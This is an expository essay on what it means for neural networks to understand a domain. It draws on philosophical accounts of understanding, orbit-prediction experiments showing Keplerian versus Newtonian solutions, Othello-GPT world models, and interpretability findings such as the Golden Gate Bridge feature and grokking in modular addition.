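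Another result on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that finding a test that is new to a model's makers is harder than keeping the questions secret. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, nearly four times the previous record, which the ARC Prize team attributed to better reasoning. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the format of the games had become public, and could have trained it on similar puzzles without seeing the secret ones. There is no proof that Anthropic did so. Guanghan Ning then tried Opus 5 on Witness, his own private set of puzzle games, where it improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

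## Understanding judged by what a system can do with what it has learned

A model can answer every new question of one kind and still fail at a different kind of task. Suppose a system has learned to predict where Mars will be next month. Asking it for more positions won't show whether it can also work out how hard the Sun pulls on Mars. In the functional sense of "understand", a system understands planetary motion only if it can use what it learned about positions for other purposes, such as working out forces.

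The examiner has to limit how much teaching the system gets on the new task. With enough labelled examples, even a network that had never seen an orbit could learn to predict forces, so success would not show that earlier learning had helped. One way to measure how much it helped is to compare the number of examples a fresh network needs to reach a given standard, $N_0$, with the number needed by a network that already predicts orbits, $N_1$. Learning about orbits reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of $N_0/N_1$. A ratio of 1 means that it did not help with this task, while a ratio of 100 suggests that the network had already learned most of what the task requires.

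She also has to know that the task is new to the system. This is easy with a small network, because she can generate all its training data herself. It is much harder with a language model, because of the contamination that also inflates benchmark scores.

### Four accounts of understanding and the tests they imply

The clerk who memorised tide tables lacked understanding according to several philosophical accounts, and each account suggests a different test. Most of this philosophy concerns understanding why something is so, which philosophers distinguish from knowing why. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, gives the example of a child who has heard that faulty wiring caused a fire. The child knows why the fire started but can't explain how faulty wiring starts one.

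Wei works in epistemic logic, the formal study of reasoning about knowledge, and writes the difference in symbols. Let $t : \varphi$ mean that $t$ explains $\varphi$, and let $K_i$ mean that person $i$ knows what follows. Knowing why $\varphi$ is true then requires one explanation,

$$\exists t\; K_i(t : \varphi),$$

while understanding why requires a further explanation of why the first one explains anything:

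$$\exists t_1 \exists t_2\; K_i\big(t_2 : (t_1 : \varphi)\big).$$

In the example, $t_1$ is the faulty wiring and $t_2$ might be the fact that current through a damaged wire heats the wood around it. Wei's newer system replaces this single step with a scale of levels, because understanding comes in degrees. A child's explanation that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round may be good enough for a schoolteacher but not for an astrophysics seminar. The logic is designed not to specify what makes one explanation better than another, and the four accounts differ on this.

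Alison Hills, in "Understanding Why" (2016), treats understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why the inner planets move faster can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. She can also infer the effect from the cause and the cause from the effect, both here and in similar cases, such as the moons of Jupiter. Henk de Regt, in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), stresses the ability to see roughly what follows from a theory without an exact calculation. An examiner who accepts these accounts should ask for explanations, rough predictions and inferences about nearby cases. With language models, the inferences are better evidence than the explanations, because explanations of well-known facts are common in the training data.

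James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) ties explanation to interventions, in which someone changes one thing from outside and sees what else changes. On this view, a person who understands an orbit knows how it would differ if the Sun's mass or the planet's speed were different. If the Sun suddenly lost half its mass, Newton's law implies that a planet on a circular orbit would be moving at exactly escape speed, so it would leave and never return. Kepler's laws describe the ellipses that planets follow, but they can't be used to predict this result because they don't include the Sun's mass. The test for a language model is whether it can predict the result of a change like this from a description of the change.

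In *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), Jonathan Kvanvig describes understanding a subject as grasping how the items in a large body of information explain and support one another. Stephen Grimm similarly describes understanding as grasping how things depend on one another. An examiner can test for this grasp by telling the system one new fact and checking whether it draws the consequences elsewhere. For example, if a model accepts that a newly discovered planet takes eight years to circle its star, it should also accept that the planet is four times as far from the star as a neighbour that takes one year.

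Michael Friedman argued in "Explanation and Scientific Understanding" (1974) that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent facts that people must accept without explanation. Philip Kitcher developed the idea by arguing that a theory unifies a field if scientists can derive many results with the same few patterns of argument. Daniel Wilkenfeld has since described understanding as compression, or having a short representation from which one can recover a lot of information. Wei points out that a short representation is useful only if it keeps enough information to support an explanation.

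An examiner might measure compression by counting the numbers a theory needs to describe the planets' orbits. Under Kepler's first two laws, describing a planet's motion in its plane takes five numbers: the size, shape and orientation of its ellipse, its period and its starting point. Eight planets therefore need 40 numbers. Kepler's third law gives all the other periods once one is known, which reduces the total to 33. Newton's law also needs 33, because each planet has a position and a velocity (two numbers each) and the Sun has a mass. Newton's theory is therefore no shorter than Kepler's for these orbits, but the same law also covers falling stones, the tides and the pull of one planet on another.

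A system can pass some of these tests and fail others. A program that simulates gravity step by step could answer Woodward's questions but couldn't explain anything in words. A language model might explain gravity well but fail to apply its own explanation.

### Ten million simulated solar systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned the mechanics behind them. They compared the difference to that between Kepler's patterns, which predict where planets will be, and Newton's laws, which explain those patterns and apply to other problems. Co-author Sendhil Mullainathan says in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that "we know how to test whether an algorithm predicts well", but that researchers also need a way to test whether it "has understood well".

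The team simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and wrote each one as a sequence of coordinates at intervals of a week or six months. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next coordinates. With 109 million parameters, it was tiny by current standards. To represent positions as tokens, the team divided each axis, which was 100 times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun, into 7,000 bins with a token for each. Each bin was about 2.1 million kilometres wide, more than five times the distance from the Earth to the Moon.

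The network predicted orbits very well. In solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 would mean they accounted for all the variation in the true positions. But a planet may move very little between two observations, which would make a high $R^2$ easier to reach. Vafa and colleagues therefore compared the network with the rule that each planet stays where it is. The network's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the rule's one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

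They then gave the network a new task, which was to predict the strength and direction of the Sun's pull on a planet. According to Newton's law, the strength is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The team fine-tuned the network on the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system. They provided the true force at 1% of the points and had the network predict the rest. They also scaled the forces so that the largest on each planet was 1, which meant that the network didn't need to know any masses. It only had to learn that the force points towards the Sun and weakens with the square of the distance.

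Its predictions were poor. The team compared them with those of an "oracle", a simple program that had the true state of the system (the positions, velocities and masses). The oracle based each prediction on the two labelled points with the most similar states, and it did well. The labelled forces therefore contained enough information for a program that used the right quantities to make good predictions.

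### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues also designed a more general test, which they call an inductive bias probe. A few examples never determine a single rule, so a learning system has to extrapolate. Its inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to adopt when several fit the data. No bias is best for every possible rule, but some suit a particular domain much better than others. If a network has learned Newtonian mechanics, the rules it adopts from a few examples about orbits should depend on Newtonian quantities.

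Their simplest example is a walker on a line with five positions. The network reads a sequence of moves (left, right or stay), and the walker's final position is the state of the sequence. Starting from position 1, the sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, so they have the same state. The probe works as follows:

1. Label each of the five positions 0 or 1 by tossing a coin.
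2. Choose 100 sequences and give each one the label of the position where it ends.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these 100 examples.
4. Have the copy predict the labels of other sequences.
5. Repeat with new coin tosses until there are 100 copies.

Let $\phi(x)$ be the state of sequence $x$, and let $\hat m_D(x)$ be the label that the copy trained on dataset $D$ predicts for it. A network respects states if its copies give the same label to two sequences that end in the same position. The measure of this is

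$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(X_i) = \hat m_D(X_j) \,\big|\, \phi(X_i) = \phi(X_j)\big).$$

A network distinguishes states if its copies often give different labels to sequences that end in different positions:

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(X_i) = \hat m_D(X_j) \,\big|\, \phi(X_i) \neq \phi(X_j)\big).$$

The probe needs both measures because a network that labelled every sequence 1 would respect states perfectly but not distinguish them at all. Even a perfect network would have a raw D-IB of only about one half, because two coin tosses agree half the time. The published scores are rescaled so that a perfect network scores 1 and an uninformative one scores 0.

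On the five-position line, the transformer scored 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them. An LSTM, an older type of network that carries a memory from one step to the next, scored 0.78 and 0.92. All the networks had learned to predict legal moves, though this was easy because staying put is always legal. On the probe, they were more likely to confuse positions that allow the same moves, such as 2 and 3, than positions that allow different ones. Networks trained on Othello moves did the same with board positions. This fits their training, which required them to predict the next move but not the location of the walker or the pieces.

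A model with a low probe score can still have learned a lot that it can reuse on new tasks. The Othello transformer scored only 0.70 and 0.62 on the probe, but after fine-tuning it could tell which player had more pieces with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for a transformer without the earlier training. The probe is stricter than this simple measure of transfer because it tests whether the network relies on the full state when it has few examples to learn from. The two measures are related, since networks with better probe scores also tended to do better on three new tasks about the board.

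Orbits don't have a short list of states, so the team adapted the probe. They described each state by the relative position and velocity of the planet and by the two masses. In each of 100 datasets, the network had to predict a different weighted sum of these numbers. Instead of checking whether two predictions were equal, the team measured how far apart they were:

$$\hat I(x_i, x_j) = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\big(\hat m_D(x_i) - \hat m_D(x_j)\big)^2\Big].$$

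This measure is 0 if the copies always make the same prediction for both orbits, and it becomes more negative as the predictions move apart. A network with a bias towards Newtonian mechanics would make similar predictions for the same pairs of orbits as an oracle with access to the true state. Instead, this network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

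### Five formulas for gravity

To find out what the network was doing instead, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of other solar systems. They then applied symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. They ran the search on five random samples of solar systems, which they call galaxies, and got five formulas:

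| Galaxy | The force is proportional to | Quantities in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $r\,\big(1.45 + \sin(1/\sin(r - 0.24))\big) \,/\, (1 + m_2 r)$ | distance and one mass |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$ | one mass, no distance |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ | one mass, no distance |
| 4 | $\sin(1/m_1 + r + 8569.2)$ | distance and one mass |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ | one mass, no distance |

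None of these resembles Newton's law. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so the method can find the law when the predictions follow it. The team concludes that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample.

The five formulas probably differ because no short formula fitted the network's predictions well, and the search returned whatever happened to fit each sample best. The same fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and the samples came from the same test set. If the predictions had closely followed one short formula, the search should have found something similar each time. The differences don't mean that the network contained five theories of gravity. Some of the formulas hardly describe a force. If $m_1$ is the planet's mass, the Galaxy 2 formula is practically a constant, because no simulated planet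 had more than a thousandth of the Sun's mass.

The network arguably lacked information it needed, because a planet's mass affects the force on it but hardly affects its orbit. A light planet and a heavy one with the same position and velocity follow almost the same path around the Sun, so their masses can't be worked out from these data. The team partly made up for this by including two true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, where each noticeably moves the other. From that network they recovered $F \propto m_1 / e^{r}$, which is simpler but still wrong. Missing masses also don't explain why the network predicted the scaled forces in our own solar system badly, since it didn't need any masses to predict them.

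### How changes in training led to Kepler or Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the orbit network had failed because of how Vafa and colleagues set up its training, and they made three changes to that setup.

Liu and colleagues began with the tokens. Before training, each token has a random vector, so the vectors for two neighbouring bins are no more alike than those for two distant ones. The network has to learn the order of all 7,000 bins from the data. They looked for a direction in the original network's token vectors that matched the true coordinates, and the best match had an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. When they plotted a circular orbit using these vectors, the circle broke up into four fuzzy clouds. A network with such a poor map of space can't represent distances well, so it is unlikely to learn a law that depends on distance.

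In smaller experiments on sine waves, they measured how the quality of the map depended on the number of bins $V$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}.$$

According to this formula, doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. The researchers avoided this problem by giving coordinates to the network as ordinary numbers instead of tokens.

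Ordinary numbers caused a new problem. To predict a long orbit, the network has to use its own predictions as input for later ones, and small errors grow until the predicted planet falls into the Sun or flies off into space. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, networks that used ordinary numbers beat those that used tokens at every data size tested. Without noise, they could do worse than the token networks when there was plenty of data. This probably explains why Vafa and colleagues, who had tried both, found that tokens worked better.

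Their last change was to the context length, which is the number of past positions the network can use. Newtonian mechanics needs only two. For a short time step $\Delta t$, a planet's next position is approximately

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - GM\,\frac{\vec r_t}{|\vec r_t|^3}\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $M$ is the Sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed, and the last term bends the path towards the Sun. The team trained one network with a context of two positions and another with a context of 100. They then looked inside each for directions that matched the gravitational force, or the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse. The table gives the $R^2$ of the best matches:

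| Quantity | Context of 2 | Context of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Properties of the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The short-context network represented force almost perfectly, as a Newtonian method requires. The long-context network instead represented the ellipse almost perfectly, which suggests that it extended a curve fitted to past positions, as Kepler might have done. Between these context lengths, the networks' solution shifted gradually from the first to the second as the context grew longer.

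The Keplerian network also made better predictions, because a curve fitted to 100 positions is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two. Anyone who chose between the networks by accuracy would therefore have rejected the one that represented the force better.

These results show that a transformer can learn to represent the force without any specialised knowledge of gravity, but restricting it to two positions helps it a lot. To predict the next position accurately from the last two, a network has to calculate something close to the last term of the equation, which is the force per unit of mass times $\Delta t^2$. The simulation was also simpler than the original because it used the same value of $GM$ for every orbit, so the force depended only on the planet's position.

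Vafa and colleagues tested what their network could do on new tasks, whereas Liu and colleagues looked for force inside theirs, which is evidence about understanding in the mechanistic sense. Liu and colleagues did not test whether their Newtonian network would learn a new task from fewer examples. They speculate that a network that had found the law could handle situations unlike any in its training. In the conference abstract of *From Kepler to Newton*, they write that the law is "impossible to learn" without the right inductive biases. This is too strong, since in their own experiments a network's map of space improved with more data, though slowly when there were many bins.

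### What orbits can show about language models

The orbit experiment shows that a network can predict a domain almost perfectly, even in cases it has not seen, and still be bad at using the law behind it. Near-perfect prediction is therefore not proof that a model understands a domain. But the experiment doesn't show that every network trained on prediction will fail this way.

The orbit network's training data did little to favor Newton's solution over Kepler's. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every planet followed an ellipse, and Kepler's laws described the data as accurately as Newton's did and about as briefly. Newton also had evidence about falling bodies, the Moon and the tides, none of which was in the network's training data. A network trained on all of these might still learn a separate heuristic for each, but a single law would at least help it predict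 more than one of them.

A language model, by contrast, has been trained on text that states Newton's law, explains it and applies it to thousands of problems. Much of its later training rewards correct solutions to problems, including physics problems. It might be able to apply the law even if it couldn't discover it from a list of coordinates, as is true of most physics students. Vafa limited his own claim, telling MIT that the team was asking only whether AI had made the leap from predictions to world models yet, not whether it could.

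Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three general language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They couldn't fine-tune these models and the full probe would have been expensive, so they put the examples in the prompt. For each of five solar systems, they gave the model 450 positions of a planet relative to the Sun, along with the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked it to fill in the other 440 values. They told the model it was a physics expert but didn't tell it that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law from them.

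The task was solvable because the masses within one solar system don't change, so the force multiplied by the squared distance is constant. In the example prompt that the team published, this product is 0.02118 for the first labelled position and 0.02119 for the next, a difference due to rounding. A model that tried this multiplication could have filled in the remaining values almost exactly. All of these models could state Newton's law when asked, so they seem to have failed to recognise a case where it applied, which is a gap in understanding in the functional sense.

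The result is still weak evidence about language models in general. The test used five solar systems and one style of prompt, and newer models have since replaced the three it tested. A model also had to write out hundreds of numbers even after it had found the rule. A better test would vary the prompt, tell the model in some versions that the values are forces, and ask for the formula as well as the numbers. This would show whether a model failed to recognise the law or failed to apply it.

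### Whether tracking states is enough

The work on orbits treats a network that uses Newton's quantities as having found the right world model. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue that a world model, which tracks the states of a domain and how they change, is not enough for the kind of understanding people have. They do not claim that AI systems can't understand. They support their argument with three cases from earlier writers.

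Gupta and Pruthi take their first example from Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after they fall. To find out whether 641 is prime, someone places 641 dominoes in an input section and tips the first. Chains of dominoes then test the number for divisors, and a row called the divisor stretch falls if the number has one. For 641, that row stays standing. A system that tracked every domino could say that a domino in the row didn't fall because its neighbours didn't fall. Gupta and Pruthi think this misses the real explanation, which is that 641 is prime.

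The French mathematician Henri Poincaré observed that checking each step of a proof doesn't satisfy most people, who also want to know why the steps come in that order. Gupta and Pruthi give the example of Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares (13, for example, is 4 + 9). Many mathematicians can easily check this proof but struggle to understand it. Following the philosopher Jeremy Avigad, Gupta and Pruthi say that someone who understands a proof can pick out its key step, explain why a step was a natural one to try, and summarise the strategy. In their view, a system that only tracks which statements follow from which can't do these things.

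In Niels Bohr's 1913 theory of the atom, electrons can occupy only certain orbits and give off light when they jump to a lower one. Bohr proposed these jumps to explain why atoms give off light only at certain sharp frequencies, but someone can picture the jumps without knowing that. Karl Popper held that a person who doesn't know about this problem can't understand the theory as a solution to it. That seems right, though it describes only one part of understanding a theory. A student who could use Bohr's orbits to calculate the frequencies would understand a good deal about the theory even if she knew nothing of its history.

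The domino case is a good test because one can say exactly what each kind of knowledge allows a system to do. A system that tracks only the dominoes can answer Woodward's questions, such as what would happen if someone removed a domino or put in 643 instead of 641, by simulating the machine. But it has to simulate the whole machine again for each number, and what it has learned doesn't help with a prime-testing machine made of water pipes. Someone who knows that both machines test for primes can predict that they will agree about 643. Gupta and Pruthi are therefore right that tracking the dominoes leaves something out. It leaves out the connection between the machines and a much shorter description of what they do.

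Knowing about primes isn't enough to explain the machine's output either. If the part that tests for divisibility by 3 is jammed, the machine will report that 9 is prime, and explaining that mistake requires tracing how the dominoes fell.

Gupta and Pruthi anticipate a defender of world models replying that the system should represent "641 is prime" as a state, alongside the positions of the dominoes. They object that if anything can be a state, the defender can explain away every failure by adding another one, and the theory can never be proved wrong. They also call the reply circular, because the defender puts understanding into the states and then claims to find it there.

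This is a fair objection to someone who adds states after each failure. It doesn't apply if the examiner chooses the states before the test, as the inductive bias probe requires. For example, she could choose "prime" and "not prime", fine-tune the system on a few labelled numbers and see whether it treats 643 like 641 or like 645, which is divisible by 5. The system might well fail, so the claim that it uses primality can be proved wrong.

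Gupta and Pruthi's argument shows that anyone who says a system has a world model also has to say which states the model represents. The two networks that Liu and colleagues trained both followed planets successfully, but one relied mainly on ellipses and the other on forces. The ellipses were better for predicting the next position, but working out what would happen if the Sun lost half its mass requires the forces.

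## Understanding judged by the mechanisms inside the model

Two networks can both track the motion of planets, one using ellipses and the other using forces, and researchers had to look inside the networks to tell them apart. Whether a model understands a domain in the mechanistic sense depends on this kind of internal difference. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for structures inside a network that match the structure of the domain, and test whether the network uses them.

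*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) sorts the field's findings into three tiers. At the lowest tier, conceptual understanding, a model has one internal feature for a thing that texts describe in many ways. In state-of-the-world understanding, it connects features into facts and tracks a situation as it changes. In principled understanding, it has replaced memorised facts with a rule that generates them. Like the unification accounts, this scheme treats understanding as making connections, and each tier connects more than the one below it.

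### Reading a network's activity and changing it

At each layer, a model holds a list of numbers for each token, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. According to a widely held hypothesis, models represent features as directions in this space, so the further the point lies along the direction for "full moon", the more strongly the model represents the text as involving a full moon.

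To look for such a direction, a researcher can train a probe. She records the model's activity on texts that mention a full moon and on texts that don't, and then fits a small classifier that gives each list of numbers $\mathbf{x}$ a score:

$$\text{score}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b.$$

She adjusts $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ until the full-moon texts score above zero and the others below. The vector $\mathbf{w}$ then points in the direction she was looking for. If the probe also sorts new texts correctly, the model's activity contains information about full moons.

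A successful probe doesn't yet show that the model has the feature the researcher had in mind. A probe trained on texts about politicians may instead detect politics, or people in general, unless the contrasting texts rule this out. Its success also doesn't show that the model uses the information, because a probe can detect information that has no effect on the model's output. A network that predicts text well is bound to contain numbers that correlate with whatever the text is about, so finding some isn't surprising.

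Researchers therefore intervene while the model is running, either adding a multiple of the direction to its activity (steering) or removing the direction (ablation). The result counts as evidence only if the output changes in the way they predicted, because enough interference with any part of a network will change its output somehow.

A probe can find only what somebody thought to look for. A model's neurons don't provide a ready-made list of features, because the model seems to store more features than it has neurons and each neuron takes part in many of them. To separate the features, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It learns to rebuild the model's activity at one layer as a sum of directions from a very long list, and its training penalises it for using many at once. The researchers then read the texts that most strongly activate each direction and name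 it. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that the method is still in dispute. Some directions are statistical artefacts, some stop working on new data, and people can misjudge what a direction represents.

### Concepts: the Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, and found millions of features. One became active when a text named the Golden Gate Bridge or described it (for example, as "the colored bridge in SF"), whether in English or another language, and when the input was a picture of the bridge. Other bridges and other sights in San Francisco activated it only weakly, so it wasn't a feature for bridges or landmarks in general.

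The researchers then held the feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, Claude ordinarily replies that it has none. With the feature amplified, it replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its towers and cables. It brought the conversation back to the bridge whatever the topic.

This shows that the feature has a causal effect specific to the bridge. It shows less about how the model ordinarily uses the feature, because nothing the model normally reads would activate it so strongly. Similarly, an electrode in someone's brain might make her see flashes of light without showing how she recognises her mother. A better test is to suppress a feature where the model would normally use it.

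Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, ran such a test on a medical question, which Queloz and Beckmann recount. Claude 3.5 Haiku was given a description of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes, and had to name the one other symptom a doctor should ask about. It answered "visual disturbances", which is right if she has preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentioned. The researchers traced which features activated which and found that the symptoms activated a preeclampsia feature, which in turn activated features for its other symptoms. When they suppressed the preeclampsia feature, Claude's leading answer became "decreased appetite", which fits an alternative diagnosis, a problem with the bile ducts. The answer would not have changed in this way if the model had gone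 straight from the words of the prompt to the words of the answer.

The bridge feature by itself is a modest kind of understanding. It lets the model recognise one thing under many descriptions, much as a person can recognise the word for "tide" in several languages without knowing what causes tides. The medical case is closer to understanding a domain, because the connections between the features follow those between the disease and its symptoms. But the tracing covered one prompt and only approximates the model's computation.

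### States of the world: networks trained on Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. All the trapped discs then change colour, so a list of the moves doesn't directly show the current position.

Othello-GPT, the network that Andrew Ng cites as evidence of understanding, was trained only on such lists and never saw a board or the rules. It learned to name legal moves, even in games that opened with C5, after Kenneth Li and colleagues had removed all such games, a quarter of the possible ones, from its training data. Li compares the network to a crow that listens outside a window while two friends call out their Othello moves, and then starts calling out legal moves itself. One of the friends finds seeds on the crow's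 perch, laid out like the position on the board. When she rearranges the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new position.

Li and colleagues first used linear probes to look for directions inside the network that stood for "black" and "white" on each square of the board, but the probes did badly. More flexible probes, which were small networks themselves, did much better, and the best were wrong about only 1.7% of squares. However, a flexible probe might be working out the position itself from scattered information in the network. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg then looked for "mine" and "yours" instead, from the point of view of the player about to move, and simple linear probes read the board almost perfectly. This makes sense because, in these terms, the rule for a legal move is the same for both players.

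Both teams also edited the network's representation of the board, switching a disc's colour or erasing a disc. The network then named moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one, so it was using its representation of the discs to choose moves.

Vafa and colleagues found in 2025 that such networks often track only enough of the board to work out the legal moves. They took Mamba networks (a different design from transformers) that already predicted Othello moves and fine-tuned them to output the whole board. These boards often had discs of the wrong colour, but their legal moves were frequently the same as those on the correct board.

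On the inductive bias probe, the Othello transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different ones. A transformer not trained on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves had made the network more likely to confuse different boards.

Probes could read the board almost perfectly even if the network tracks only part of it, partly because the tests are not equally strict. If a probe misreads about 1.7% of squares and its errors are independent, it gets all 64 squares right only about a third of the time ($0.983^{64} \approx 0.33$). A probe also shows only what someone can extract from a network. Vafa and colleagues point out that when someone can extract several descriptions of a situation, the probe doesn't show which one the network uses. The interventions don't fully settle this, because a network that tracked only the discs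 that affect legal moves would also respond when researchers flipped one of those discs.

The games a network is trained on seem to determine how much of the board influences its moves. Li and colleagues measured how strongly each square influenced the chosen move. In a network trained on random games, the influence came mainly from the squares that made the move legal. In one trained on championship games, distant squares also had influence, as one would expect if the network was predicting good moves as well as legal ones.

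Nanda and colleagues also noticed that their network used its representation of the board less near the end of a game, when few empty squares are left and simple heuristics may be enough. So Othello networks have a world model, but it models what their task required, and it may be incomplete even for that task.

### Principles: how a network learned to add on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap around to 0 when they reach a fixed value, called the modulus. With the days of the week numbered from 0 (Monday) to 6 (Sunday), four days after Saturday (5) is Wednesday (2), so 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 and worked out in unusual detail how it computed the answers.

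The network places the numbers around a circle and adds them as rotations. With a modulus of 7, each step is a seventh of a full turn, or 51.4°. The number 5 becomes a rotation of 257.1° and the number 4 a rotation of 205.7°. Together they make 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the position of the number 2. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 7, because a full turn leads back to the same position.

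It doesn't store angles as such. For each number, it stores the sine and cosine of the angle, and it combines them with two identities from school trigonometry. If $w = 2\pi/P$ is the angle of one step for modulus $P$, then

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

For 5 + 4, the first line gives $0.20 - 0.42 = -0.22$, which is the cosine of 102.9°. The network then gives each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. The score is the cosine of the angle left after turning back $c$ steps, so it reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer.

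The trouble is that a cosine is nearly flat around its maximum, so neighbouring answers score almost as well. With a modulus of 113, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. The network gets round this by doing the same sum on several circles at once, some of which turn faster than others, and adding the scores. Two circles are enough to show the effect for 5 + 4 modulo 7:

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
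|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One turn per 7 steps | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Two turns per 7 steps | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The runners-up on the slow circle are the neighbours 1 and 3, while on the fast circle they are 5 and 6. Only the right answer scores high on both, so adding the scores increases its lead from 0.38 to 1.60. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five circles, which made 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 turns per 113 steps. With equal weights, the right answer would score 5 in total and its nearest neighbours about −2.

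The evidence that the network works this way is very strong. When the researchers removed the five frequencies from its computation, its performance fell to the level of guessing. When they removed the other 95% of frequencies, performance improved slightly. They also replaced the network's output scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, and the error on unseen problems fell to about a fifth of what it had been, so the formula was a cleaner version of what the network was computing.

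### The late shift from memorising to generalising

The network did not start with this method. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and soon got all of those right while still failing on most of the others. Someone judging it by its behaviour at that point would have correctly concluded that it had memorised its training data. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

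Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies mattered, so they could measure the two methods separately during training. They removed the five frequencies to test memorisation alone, and removed everything else to test the circles alone. The circles improved gradually, long before the jump. Training also included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that favours a compact method over thousands of stored answers. The jump came while weight decay was removing the stored answers. Until then, according to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which built on this work, noise from the memorised method had badly interfered with the general one. The jump never occurred in networks trained without weight decay or something like it.

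So for a period the network contained most of a general method for modular addition, but its answers showed almost no sign of it. Someone could have predicted the jump by examining the network's internals, but not by testing its behaviour.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating model trained to do modular addition with pictures of numbers also generalised late and used the trigonometric identities. But a task doesn't determine which mechanism a network learns. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the training settings led networks to learn qualitatively different ways of doing the same sums.

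What researchers find also depends on how they analyze the model. Networks can learn to multiply modulo a prime number, but for years their method looked disordered, with every frequency in use at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this appearance to the analysis, which used mathematics suited to addition. The version suited to multiplication showed a simple method, in which the network turns each number into an exponent and adds the exponents on a circle. For example, modulo 7, the number 5 is $3^5$ and 4 is $3^4$. The exponents add up to 9, and powers of 3 repeat every six steps, so the answer is $3^9 = 3^3 = 6$. Direct multiplication gives the same result, since 5 × 4 = 20, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. As with "mine" and "yours" in Othello, the structure was there before researchers looked for it in the right terms, so a failed search is weak evidence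 that a model has no such structure.

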